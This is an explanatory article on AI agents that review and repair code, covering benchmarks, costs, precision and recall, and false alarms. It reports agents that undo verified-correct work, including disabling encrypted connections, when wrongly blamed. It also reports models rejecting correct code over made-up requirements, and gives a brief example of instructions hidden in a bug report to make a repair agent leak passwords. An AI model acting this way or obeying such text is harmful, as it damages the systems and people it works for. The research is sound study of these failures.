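# Delegating code review and bug fixing to AI agents: the risks, and how teams catch the errors

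## How AI agents review and repair code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. For decades the reviewer was a colleague, but now it is often an AI agent. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses each step, such as opening a file or running a command. It receives the result and continues until the task is finished. A review agent reads a proposed change, explores the surrounding code and reports problems. A repair agent takes a bug report or a review finding, edits the code and submits a fix. Both run at any hour, and a team can connect them so that people see very little of what they exchange. Whether that is safe depends on which errors get through each step between the first proposal and the release.

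### One small change

Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders above $50, and a customer complains about paying $6 for shipping on an order of exactly $50. A developer finds the line of code that compares the order total with 50 and changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". She makes this change in her own copy of the repository, which stores the project's files and their history. She then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. Anyone who looks at the pull request sees the diff, which shows the lines a change adds, removes or alters. In this case, the diff shows one line removed and one line added.

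Opening the pull request starts the automatic tests, which are short programs that run parts of the shop on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test might put a $60 order through the checkout and confirm that shipping is free. If the tests pass, a colleague reads the diff and approves it. Someone then merges the pull request, which means accepting the change into the main code. Minutes or weeks later, the team releases the new version by installing it on the machines that serve customers.

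Programmers arrived at this review routine by giving up rigour for speed. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace it to the formal inspections of 1976, which had a moderator, fixed roles and written checklists. In some cases these inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing began, but few teams had time for the meetings. Open-source projects reviewed code by e-mail instead, and after 2008 the code-hosting platform GitHub popularised the pull request. Later, teams began to require that changes pass tests before a person reviewed them, so that reviewers could focus on design and on whether the change did what was requested.

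Besides finding bugs, code review serves to pass on knowledge of the code, train junior colleagues and maintain common standards, according to Kamalı and colleagues. All of these keep a program maintainable. A colleague who reviews a change to the shipping rule learns where that rule is in the code. She may also ask why the number 50 is in the middle of the checkout code, where the next person who needs to change it will have trouble finding it. An agent can raise that question too, but if it does all the reviewing, nobody on the team learns about the shipping rule, and a count of bugs found does not measure that loss.

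### What a review agent does

Opening a pull request usually starts the agent. A team can also have its own scripts request a review. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a product notice of October 2, announced this option for the company's review agent. The agent then reads the diff and the author's description of the change.

The next step, searching the rest of the repository, matters most for a change like the shop's. The diff looks fine, but a search for other uses of the $50 threshold would turn up the code that writes the confirmation e-mail, which still has the old rule and will tell the customer that shipping costs $6. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) describes how the company rebuilt its agent around this kind of exploration. The agent makes a plan for long pull requests, and it reads linked bug reports to spot code that looks reasonable by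 itself but does not meet the requirement. It also records problems as it finds them, because an earlier version that waited until the end often lost its early discoveries. Since September the agent has also had a wider set of command-line tools for checking the code under review, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026).

An agent's first list of possible bugs includes some false ones. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a tool that runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs, checks their findings to remove mistakes, and ranks the rest by severity. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example of this checking at GitHub. One AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was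 missing, but a file outside the diff already handled missing products, so the system had grounds to drop the warning.

The agent posts the remaining findings as comments on the relevant lines of the pull request, often with a suggested correction. Sometimes no findings remain, and in March 2026 GitHub's agent left no comments in 29% of its reviews.

A short diff can still do harm. Anthropic describes a one-line change to one of its live services, the kind that reviewers normally approve quickly. Its review agents flagged the change as critical because it would have broken the service's login checks, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Anthropic chose this example, and a single success does not show how many such changes the agents miss.

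### What a repair agent does

A repair agent starts from a description of a problem, such as a customer's complaint, a failed test, or a reviewer's comment. It first looks for the fault much as a programmer would, by searching the code for relevant terms and, where it can, running the program to reproduce the error. Then it edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Once all the tests pass, it opens a pull request with an explanation of its changes.

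In a real case from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), someone assigned a bug report to GitHub's Copilot agent, which wrote a patch and submitted it with a detailed description. A human reviewer raised an objection, and the agent revised the code and replied to the comment.

The weak point of this procedure is that the agent stops once the tests pass, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the shop's repair agent had added a special exception for orders of exactly $50.00, every test might have passed while customers paying in euros were still being charged. Programmers call a fix that passes the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

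That case comes from a collection also called AIDev, which many studies of agents' pull requests could draw on. It holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. For 33,596 of them, from the more popular projects, it also includes the review comments and edit history. The data ends on August 1, 2025, so any finding based on it concerns models that are well over a year old. In September 2026 alone, GitHub counted more than a hundred times as many pull requests started by agents as AIDev holds, although GitHub's count includes private code and more agents.

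### When agents sit on both sides

Used together, the two kinds of agent form a loop. A repair agent opens a pull request, which triggers a review agent, whose comments go back to the repair agent as new work. GitHub sells every part of this loop. GitHub (2026) announced in August that its review agent could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including those by the company's own coding agent. Since September, the reviewer has also closed its own comments when a new edit deals with them. If a team also allows automatic merging once the tests pass and no comment is open, code can be merged without any human involvement. Anthropic's tool does not approve pull requests, and the company leaves that decision to a human.

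It is hard to establish how often AI reviews code written by agents in practice. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for the signatures that agents leave. They identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents, of which 248,641, or 8.8%, had received at least one AI review. The quarterly number of these reviewed pull requests rose from under a hundred at the start of 2025 to roughly 80,000 by that summer. In most cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The first AI review typically arrived within minutes.

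Selvanayagam and Ghaleb tracked only reviews by AI, so a human may also have read any of these pull requests. Agents may also have reviewed some pull requests outside the 8.8%, because the count misses agents without a recognisable signature. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a separate study of public projects, found that agents' pull requests are reviewed less often than people's, though the gap has been narrowing.

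Some developers object on principle to a model reviewing its own code. When Anthropic launched its review tool, one said that having Claude review what Claude had written "does not even meet minimum safety standard", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*. The objection holds to the extent that a model overlooks the same mistakes in review as it did while writing, and that overlap can be measured.

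### A reviewer for a few dollars

Agents now write a large part of the code that needs reviewing. GitHub's yearly statistics, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), show that more than 40% of the platform's pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an outside index last updated in early November, found a lower share, with a visible mark of an agent on 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests. Both figures can be right, because the index misses private code and agents that leave no visible mark. The best figure for reviewing is from March 2026, when GitHub said its own agent did more than one in five of all code reviews on the platform and 12,000 organisations were running it on every pull request.

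Anthropic's account of its own engineers explains the demand for AI code review. Code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and reviewers could not keep up, so they only skimmed many pull requests. Before the company put review agents on nearly all pull requests, 16% received substantive comments; afterwards 54% did. Anthropic published these figures to launch a product, and they count comments rather than confirmed bugs. Some of the rise surely reflects problems that a tired reviewer would have missed, but the figures don't show how much. In November, when Anthropic released more review agents, Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, still described the queue of unreviewed pull requests as the new constraint.

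Anthropic's reviews in March took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. GitHub's newest settings are cheaper. Pogorelec reports a median cost of $0.19 and a median time of four minutes for Lite, the lightest setting; $1.18 and four minutes for Balanced, the middle one; and $7.90 and 12 minutes for Max, the most thorough.

At these prices, a team can reasonably ask for a full review of every change, including the one-line changes that people tend to approve with little scrutiny, and another review after each correction. A fix submitted at three in the morning can be reviewed immediately. It still has to wait for the person who decides which comments to act on and whether to merge. If that person is already overloaded, a reviewer that comments on three times as many pull requests may only give them more to skim.

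### How good is a reviewer?

Suppose the shop's pull requests for one month contain 20 bugs, and the review agent reports 16 problems. Twelve of the reports identify real bugs, each a different one, and the other four are false alarms about correct code. The agent misses the remaining eight bugs. Recall is the share of real bugs that a reviewer reports, which here is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, which here is 12 out of 16, or 75%.

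A reviewer needs both high recall and high precision. An agent that flagged every line would reach 100% recall but be useless, and one that flagged only an occasional obvious bug could have perfect precision while missing most of the others.

In GitHub's tests, as Pogorelec reports them, 75% of the review comments from the Balanced setting pointed to real issues. GitHub estimated that Balanced caught 61% of all the issues present, and that Max, the most expensive setting as of December 2026, caught 67%, leaving about a third unreported.

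Recall is harder to measure than precision because nobody has a list of all the bugs in last month's code. Researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which are collections of past changes whose bugs are already known. Precision is easier to estimate because developers react to comments, but their reactions can mislead. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. Actual precision might be much lower than 99%, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Adoption, the share of suggestions that developers accept, is also an imperfect measure of precision. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found higher adoption for suggestions from humans than for those from agents, but some of the rejected suggestions may have been correct.

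### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is a missed bug. The shop's review agent never opens the file with the confirmation e-mail, so it posts no comment, and customers get wrong totals for a month.

A repair agent can also break working code. It might correct the $50 comparison in code that the refund page also uses, causing refunds that previously worked to fail. Programmers call this a regression, and it can be worse than the problem the agent was asked to fix.

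Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. For example, a developer may see that an AI agent left no comments on a diff, assume the code is sound, and approve it without reading it. An agent with a recall of 60% misses 40% of bugs, so the absence of comments is weak evidence that the code is correct. Overtrust makes each missed bug more dangerous because the person who might have caught it has stopped looking.

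An outsider can use an agent to harm its owner. Agents read text that strangers write, especially bug reports, and a repair agent may also have permission to run commands and change code. For example, someone could hide instructions in a complaint about a shop's shipping costs, and an agent that followed them might send that person the shop's passwords.

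## Running an AI review: which bugs it finds and misses

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, built a benchmark called CRBugBench to measure the recall of review agents. Published in October 2026, it contains 1,800 pull requests with bugs that people had confirmed, 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at a large company. Their paper is titled *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, after factories that run in the dark because nobody works there. In a lights-off software factory, AI both writes and reviews the code.

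### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge. The team gathered 1.4 million review discussions from popular projects and threw out comments from bots and comments that the author of the change had rejected. A language model then removed remarks about style, naming and other matters that are not bugs from a sample of the rest. For each remaining bug, the review agent receives the pull request as it stood when the human reviewer commented.

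Reviewers missed the other half of the bugs, which were reported after the merge. To find the change that caused each one, the team worked backwards from the repair. They used Git, the program that stores a project's history, to look up the pull request that had last changed the lines the repair removed or altered, and treated it as the suspected cause. This method often picks the wrong pull request, because a change that only tidied a line looks the same in the history as one that broke it. The team therefore used a language model to check 1,168 suspected pull requests, and it ruled out more than a third of them. When the researchers checked 40 bugs from the finished collection by hand, 37 were real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

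This method has trouble with bugs like the one in the shop's confirmation e-mail, which still applies the old shipping rule. The fix would change a line in the e-mail code, and Git would trace that line to whoever wrote it, perhaps years earlier, when it was correct. But the bug came from a later change that edited only the checkout, so the language model would probably discard the case. Bugs that a change leaves behind in other files are therefore likely to be rare among the post-merge tasks. Since agents find such bugs hard, their scores on those tasks may be somewhat too high.

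In each task, the agent gets a working copy of the repository, the diff, and the pull request's title and description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first. Three language models from different companies then compare each finding with the known bug and decide by majority vote whether they match. On a sample of 40 reviews, these verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers'. The main score is the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the first five findings, on the assumption that a busy developer won't read much further.

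### What the agents found

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. An average review took just under ten minutes and cost $2.97, far less than the $15 to $25 that Anthropic quoted for its multi-agent reviews in March. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, five months before Opus 5, scored 47.7%.

The table shows six of the ten models. All of them ran in the same harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and keeps it working until the task is done.

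| Model | Found, of bugs people caught before merge | Found, of bugs people reported after merge | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

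Every model did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which are the ones a team most wants an agent to catch. Even Opus 5 missed more than a third of them. Because of how the benchmark was built, human reviewers had caught only about half of all the bugs in it. Yang, He and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1%.

Some of the progress since February comes from longer reviews. Opus 5 listed about six findings per pull request, compared with about two for Opus 4.6. If only the first finding counts, the score rose 6 points, from 36% to 42%, compared with 24 points in the headline figures. The longer lists contained more of the real bugs, but someone has to read them, and CRBugBench does not record how many of the other findings were false alarms.

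### What makes a bug hard to find

Yang, He and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each characteristic of a pull request or bug matters when the others stay the same. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of finding a bug are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, and an odds ratio is the number by which a characteristic multiplies those odds. If an agent finds 70 of every 100 bugs in pull requests that add a feature, its odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The odds ratio for pull requests that fix a bug is 0.52, which lowers the odds to 2.33 × 0.52, or about 1.2. The agent would then find about 55 of every 100 bugs in comparable bug fixes.

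This matters a lot for a team that also uses a repair agent, because nearly everything a repair agent submits is a bug fix. The authors suspect that a reviewing agent focuses more on whether the fix works than on whether it breaks something else, but they did not test this. The problem is at least smaller with Opus 5, whose lead over the other models was largest on new features and bug fixes.

Agents also find fewer bugs in large diffs. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of changed lines, measured on a logarithmic scale, has an odds ratio of 0.59, which would take the same agent from finding 70 bugs in 100 to finding 58. A diff that mixes several kinds of change, such as program code, tests and configuration files, lowers the odds further. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, found a similar effect of size in everyday use when they compared 15 AI review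 tools on public pull requests from February to April 2026. Their score, which combines recall and precision, was nearly 28 percentage points lower for pull requests of 1,000 lines or more than for those of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall fell. The drop was similar for all the tools, so switching tools is unlikely to prevent it. Splitting unrelated changes into separate pull requests might help, although neither study tested this by comparing the same change split and unsplit.

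Whether a bug is visible in the diff has the largest effect on detection. The odds that an agent finds a bug are 2.6 times as high when a reader could recognise it from the changed lines alone as when recognising it requires other files, knowledge of the project or a trial run. An agent that finds half of the bugs requiring this extra information should find about 72% of those visible in the diff. Agents also do better on severe bugs and worse on usability problems, perhaps because their makers train and instruct them to concentrate on serious faults. The programming language made no clear difference, and neither did the size of the repository after adjusting for the size of the diff.

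The study's most worrying result is that performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code (probably percentage points, since the paper uses the percent sign that way elsewhere). Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, against 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. The private repositories are also much larger, averaging more than 100,000 source files each against about 3,000 for the public projects, and they rely on internal knowledge that was not in any model's training data. Some of the public bugs and their fixes may have been in that data, which would inflate the open-source scores. A company with a large private codebase should therefore expect considerably less than 71.9%.

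### Right file, wrong diagnosis

When an agent misses a bug, it has usually opened the file that contains it. Across six of the stronger models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on something in that file in 80.2%, but they described the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 commented on the right file in 91.9% of runs and described the bug in 75%. The file is usually part of the diff, so it is easy to find. Agents have more trouble seeing what is wrong with the code, and the evidence for that may be in another file or in the manual of a library the program uses.

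Agents also miss bugs when they trust a description or a line of code that is wrong. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition didn't match its intended behavior as described in both a code comment and the pull request, but every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Human reviewers can make the same mistake. But repair agents write long, confident descriptions of their own changes, and in a loop between two agents, the reviewing agent may be the only reader of a mistaken description.

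Running the code would expose some of these errors, because comments don't affect what a program does. But the agents seldom ran code. It made up only 8% of their steps, while reading and searching made up 75%. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also worked for longer. Half of its runs lasted more than 35 steps, while half of Sol's ended by step 17. In a task from yt-dlp, a video downloader, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on some of them and reported that it worked on only two of nine. In another project, it installed the development tools it needed and built the program to prove that a file was missing from the result. Other models missed both bugs. These are single cases, and the study did not measure how recall would change if agents had to run the code every time.

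The yt-dlp case also shows that an agent could reach parts of the internet despite the test's restrictions, so in principle it could have looked up the later fix. An AI-assisted audit of the runs found no cheating.

### What more money buys

To find more bugs, a team can pay for a stronger model, let the model reason for longer, change its instructions or run several agents on the same pull request. Yang, He and colleagues measured all four options, and their figures allow a rough comparison of value for money. The last column of the table below assumes that one pull request in ten contains a bug like those in the benchmark. If only one in twenty does, each additional bug found costs twice as much.

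| Change to the review | Additional bugs found, per 100 | Extra cost per review | Cost per additional bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 instead of GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | $2.35 | about $150 |
| Wider prompt for Opus 4.8 | 5.8 | $0.18 | about $30 |
| Wider prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.3 | none (saves $0.18) | none |
| Second agent revises Sol's review | 2.2 | $1.86 | about $840 |
| Another agent merges five reviews by Sol | 4.7 | $8.00 | about $1,700 |

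The standard instructions in Copilot CLI tell the model to report only important problems. The wider prompt asks it to explore more, list everything it finds and then rank the list. This gave the best trade-off for most models because they ranked well enough that the additional findings did not push the real bugs far down. It made little difference to Opus 5, whose score rose by 0.3 points on bugs caught before the merge and fell by 1.8 on those found later. The authors think that training has already taught the newest models the behaviour that such prompts ask for. A team's prompt may therefore stop being useful within months as newer models come out.

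Using several agents was a poor use of money. When a lead agent handed parts of the work to helpers, the review found 6 percentage points more of the bugs that people had missed, but 3.7 points fewer of those that people had caught. An agent can also call helpers without being asked. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, Opus 5 called nine per review on average and the bill rose sharply, but the results were worse than in Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI is made by GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so an independent comparison of the two harnesses would be useful.

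Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. Again, the simplest methods worked best. The study covered finding bugs in general rather than reviewing pull requests.

Longer reasoning helps, up to a point. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model, went from about 36% at its lowest reasoning setting to 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. But it had already reached 56% at the setting used in the main comparison, so the highest setting added about one percentage point.

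How much a better model helps depends on the harness around it. Zhang and colleagues built a review agent with 11 specialised helpers and a fixed procedure for fetching relevant code, then tested it with three combinations of models. Each combination found exactly 48 of the known issues, or 35%, although not the same 48. In a much simpler agent, which reads the diff and some surrounding code in one pass, recall varied by 15 points across four model families. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their agent's fixed procedure determined what any model could notice. A team whose agent fetches code by a fixed procedure could therefore pay for a new model and find no more bugs.

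### Why another benchmark found only a third

In November 2026, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues reported in *CR-Bench-v2* that the best review agents they tested detected only about 33% of known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, detected 8.1%. Both figures are far below the 71.9% from CRBugBench.

Researchers at the software company Nutanix tested AI review agents on 174 pull requests from 11 open-source Python projects. Their strongest model was GPT-5.2, from 2025, and the others were smaller. Apart from Gemini Code Assist, whose workings Google does not disclose, the agents saw only the title, description and diff, and could not open other files or run anything. Some agents answered once, while others had to look again for bugs they had missed. Looking again improved every model's results.

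GPT-5 mini was tested in both studies, which allows a fairer comparison. When it had to look again, it found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, all of which people reported after the merge. It found 33.4% of the same broad kind of bug in the post-merge half of CRBugBench. The match is partly luck, because GPT-5 mini could search the repository only in CRBugBench. Still, it suggests that most of the difference between one third and seven tenths comes from the newer models in CRBugBench and from its easier half, the bugs that people had already caught.

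Some of the tasks in CR-Bench-v2 may also be impossible. Pereira and colleagues used the same line-by-line history to find the pull request behind each bug, and they kept only cases that pointed to a single one. But they did not check that this pull request had introduced the bug. More than a third of CRBugBench's candidates failed that check. If the pull request only tidied the line, the agent has little chance of finding anything, and even a perfect reviewer would score below 100%.

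Grades also vary with the model that assigns them. Pereira and colleagues had three models grade the same review comments by GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of the comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 36.6% useful. The three models' results were closer on whether a review had found the known bug, but still ranged from 28.2% to 37.4% for GPT-5 mini's second attempts. Two agents' scores are comparable only if the same model graded both.

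Other benchmarks use human review comments as the answer key. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, March 2026) found that eight models, shown only the diff, raised 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. These low scores are hard to interpret because human reviewers make petty comments that an agent is right to leave out, and they miss real bugs that an agent gets no credit for finding.

Lists of issues written by experts are also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues examined a set of 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. Each further review of the same pull requests found more real issues. The list also lacked 41 other concerns, each raised by at least three independent tools. The researchers therefore also ranked the tools by whether developers acted on their suggestions. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision but not on recall. A developer may put off fixing a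 real bug, and an expert may list a problem that the project's developers don't care about, so what counts as a miss depends on the method. Zhang works at Martian, the company that runs the benchmark, and two of the co-authors work for companies whose tools it ranks.

Figures from the companies that sell review tools deserve the most suspicion. Greptile reported that its tool caught 82% of the bugs in its own test. When a rival, Augment Code, ran its own evaluation on the same five repositories, Greptile's tool scored 45%, according to DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. DeepSource also sells code review, but anyone can compare the two published figures. The test had only about 50 bugs, so a few doubtful cases could move the result by several points, but they could hardly explain the 37-point gap.

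*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) concludes that a score describes a whole workflow, including the tools, instructions and grading method. So a team can't take its own miss rate from any of these tables. The ranking of agents within one test and the list of conditions that make bugs hard to find carry over better to other workflows.

### Security bugs

A security bug gives an attacker a way in, and ordinary use of the program may never reveal it. Yang, Yang and colleagues tested whether agents can spot such bugs in the changes that introduced them, in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026). Their benchmark, published in October, contains 265 changes to nine widely used programs, including the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. For most of the changes, the team ran an attack on three versions of the program. The attack had to fail before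 the change, succeed after it and fail again after the developers' repair. This is stronger evidence of which change introduced a bug than the line history used by the other benchmarks.

The agents were told to look for security problems, but not what the problem was or where. An agent got credit only if it explained the cause of the bug, so a vague warning about the right line did not count. Eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the bugs. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three quarters, with no statistically significant difference between them. They differed far more in price and speed. Opus 5.5 averaged $0.44 and under two minutes per review, Grok 4.6 $3.20 and almost 13 minutes, and GLM 5.3 $4.99 and 21 minutes. Opus 5.5 was also the grader, which might raise doubts about its own result, but using another grader changed only seven of its 265 verdicts.

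These agents failed in much the same way as those in CRBugBench. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the bug but gave the wrong cause. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program later releases, which an attacker may be able to exploit. All eight agents commented on the file, but four said the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite fault. A repair agent that acts on such a diagnosis can resolve the comment without fixing the vulnerability. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), another study of security review, likewise scores whether a reviewer rejects a pull request separately from whether it identifies the flaw, because a reviewer can make the right decision for the wrong reason.

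On average, the agents found 73% of the bugs that misuse memory but only 52% of logic errors, where the code runs normally but enforces the wrong rule. They found 70% of the bugs that involved one file and 39% of those that involved five or more. All eight models missed the same 23 bugs, 13 of which were logic errors. The projects were all written in C, C++ or Rust, languages common in low-level software, so the figures may not apply to an online shop, where security bugs are more often logic errors, such as a page that shows one customer's orders to another.

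Specialised security tools gave mixed results. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's Codex Security cost five times as much as an ordinary review, and its recall was 8.3 points lower, mainly because it often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised the recall of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. The number of findings per review also rose from 2.5 to more than eight. The harness caught six bugs that every model had missed in ordinary review, but each of those reports contained at least 14 findings, and a developer would have had to pick out the right one.

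### Newer models

Opus 5, the strongest model in CRBugBench, is no longer new, and the security benchmark gives some idea of how quickly models have improved since. Yang, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had documented in July, in the same harness with the same reasoning effort. Recall rose from 55.8% with the older model to 76.2% with the newer one. GPT-6 Sol found 58 bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol had found. The largest gains were on logic errors and on calculations that overflow the space reserved for a number. GPT-6 Luna, the small model of the same generation, matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about two cents per review. The bugs were public, so the models could have seen them in training, but recall did not clearly drop for bugs repaired after a model's training data ended. Memorization therefore probably doesn't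 explain much of the improvement.

The available test of a newer model on ordinary bugs comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells code reviews. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, September 2026) reports early results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught 61.3% of the labelled bugs, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.2% for Opus 5. On harder reviews that involved several files, Astra caught 57.1%, Sol 47.6% and Opus 5 42.9%. Those percentages match 12, 10 and 9 bugs out of 21, so Astra's lead over Sol on the harder reviews may be only two bugs. Astra costs two and a half times as much as Sol for the same amount of text.

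Sol scored almost 9 points higher than Opus 5 in CodeRabbit's test but almost 15 points lower on CRBugBench. The two tests used different bugs, instructions and harnesses, and nothing published so far shows which of these differences reversed the ranking. A team choosing between the two models would learn more by running both on a few dozen of its own past bugs.

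## Sorting the findings: false alarms and needless fixes

In GitHub's own tests, about a quarter of review findings were false alarms. Before anyone edits the code, someone should try to reproduce each finding by making the program fail in the way the agent described. If the program fails that way, the team fixes the code; otherwise, the team dismisses the finding and writes down the reason.

Suppose the shop's review agent warns that some customers with orders of exactly $50 will still pay for shipping, because adding up many small prices can give 49.9999999 instead of 50. A developer can write a short test that puts such an order through the checkout. If the test order is charged $6 for shipping, the finding is real, and the same test will later show whether the fix works. But if the shop stores its prices in whole cents, the total is exactly 5,000 and the test passes. The developer then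 explains this in a reply and closes the comment.

A passing test doesn't always mean a reported bug is a false alarm, since some bugs appear only under heavy traffic or on one kind of phone. Developers can't check comments about a confusing name or a clumsy design by reproducing a bug, so someone who knows the project has to judge them.

A developer's written reason for rejecting a finding is useful later. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange in which CodeRabbit's agent warned of an endless loop in code that loads questions page by page. The developer replied that the loop would end because the server decides whether there is another page. CodeRabbit can store such feedback and use it in later reviews. A mistaken reason could then hide a real bug, so reasons should be specific enough for a colleague to check.

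### What a false alarm costs

Every false alarm takes time to check and makes developers less willing to read the next comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026), which takes its title from a developer's reply to GitHub's review agent, cites earlier research that found false alarms to be a major reason developers lose trust in AI reviewers. Developers who stop reading the comments also miss the real problems, however many of them the agent finds.

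If nobody checks a finding, a repair agent may "fix" code that works. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested how agents react when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem. The study covered 14 models in Claude Code and six kinds of work, and each run began with work that was verifiably correct. The agent had no access to the facts that would have settled the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

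Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax M2.7 in 60.1%. In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate setting for an error. Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would turn off encrypted connections, but removed it anyway. In more than half of the runs where Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence that the work was right.

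When the researchers told agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%, averaged over GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four harnesses. All the accusations in the study were false, so it could not measure how often the rule would stop an agent from fixing a real fault. That risk is probably smaller in code review, because the agent can usually get the evidence by running the program. A team could therefore require its repair agent to have a test that fails on the current code before acting on a finding.

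### How often models reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, short programs with written requirements and asked whether the code met them. One prompt asked only for a verdict, while the fullest also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code. The models rejected a large share of the programs labelled correct, and the share was larger with the fullest prompt. Nearly half of their explanations claimed that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had made up.

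A replication from November makes these results look much less alarming. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models on the same programs and on Java versions of some of them. The models were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, mostly the small, cheap members of their families. Farrag also checked whether the programs labelled correct really were correct.

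| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six current models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six current models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first row shows averages that Farrag calculated from Jin and Chen's results. Newer models account for part of the drop to the second row, but the settings and system instructions changed too. The remaining drop comes largely from mistakes in the answer key. For one of the three collections of programs, the original study's code defined the tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded was marked as passing, including 252 buggy ones. Farrag produced the audited labels by running stronger tests where they existed and setting aside the programs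 whose labels the tests contradicted.

Many of the remaining "false" alarms were also correct. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, 135 of the supposedly correct programs were rejected by at least one model. Farrag searched for inputs that would break these programs and found that 77 were defective. In 29 more the requirement was ambiguous, and in only 23 did the search find nothing wrong. The other six kept an earlier classification. Two more defective programs turned up elsewhere, for a total of 79. Removing those 79 produced most of the change from the audited to the corrected labels.

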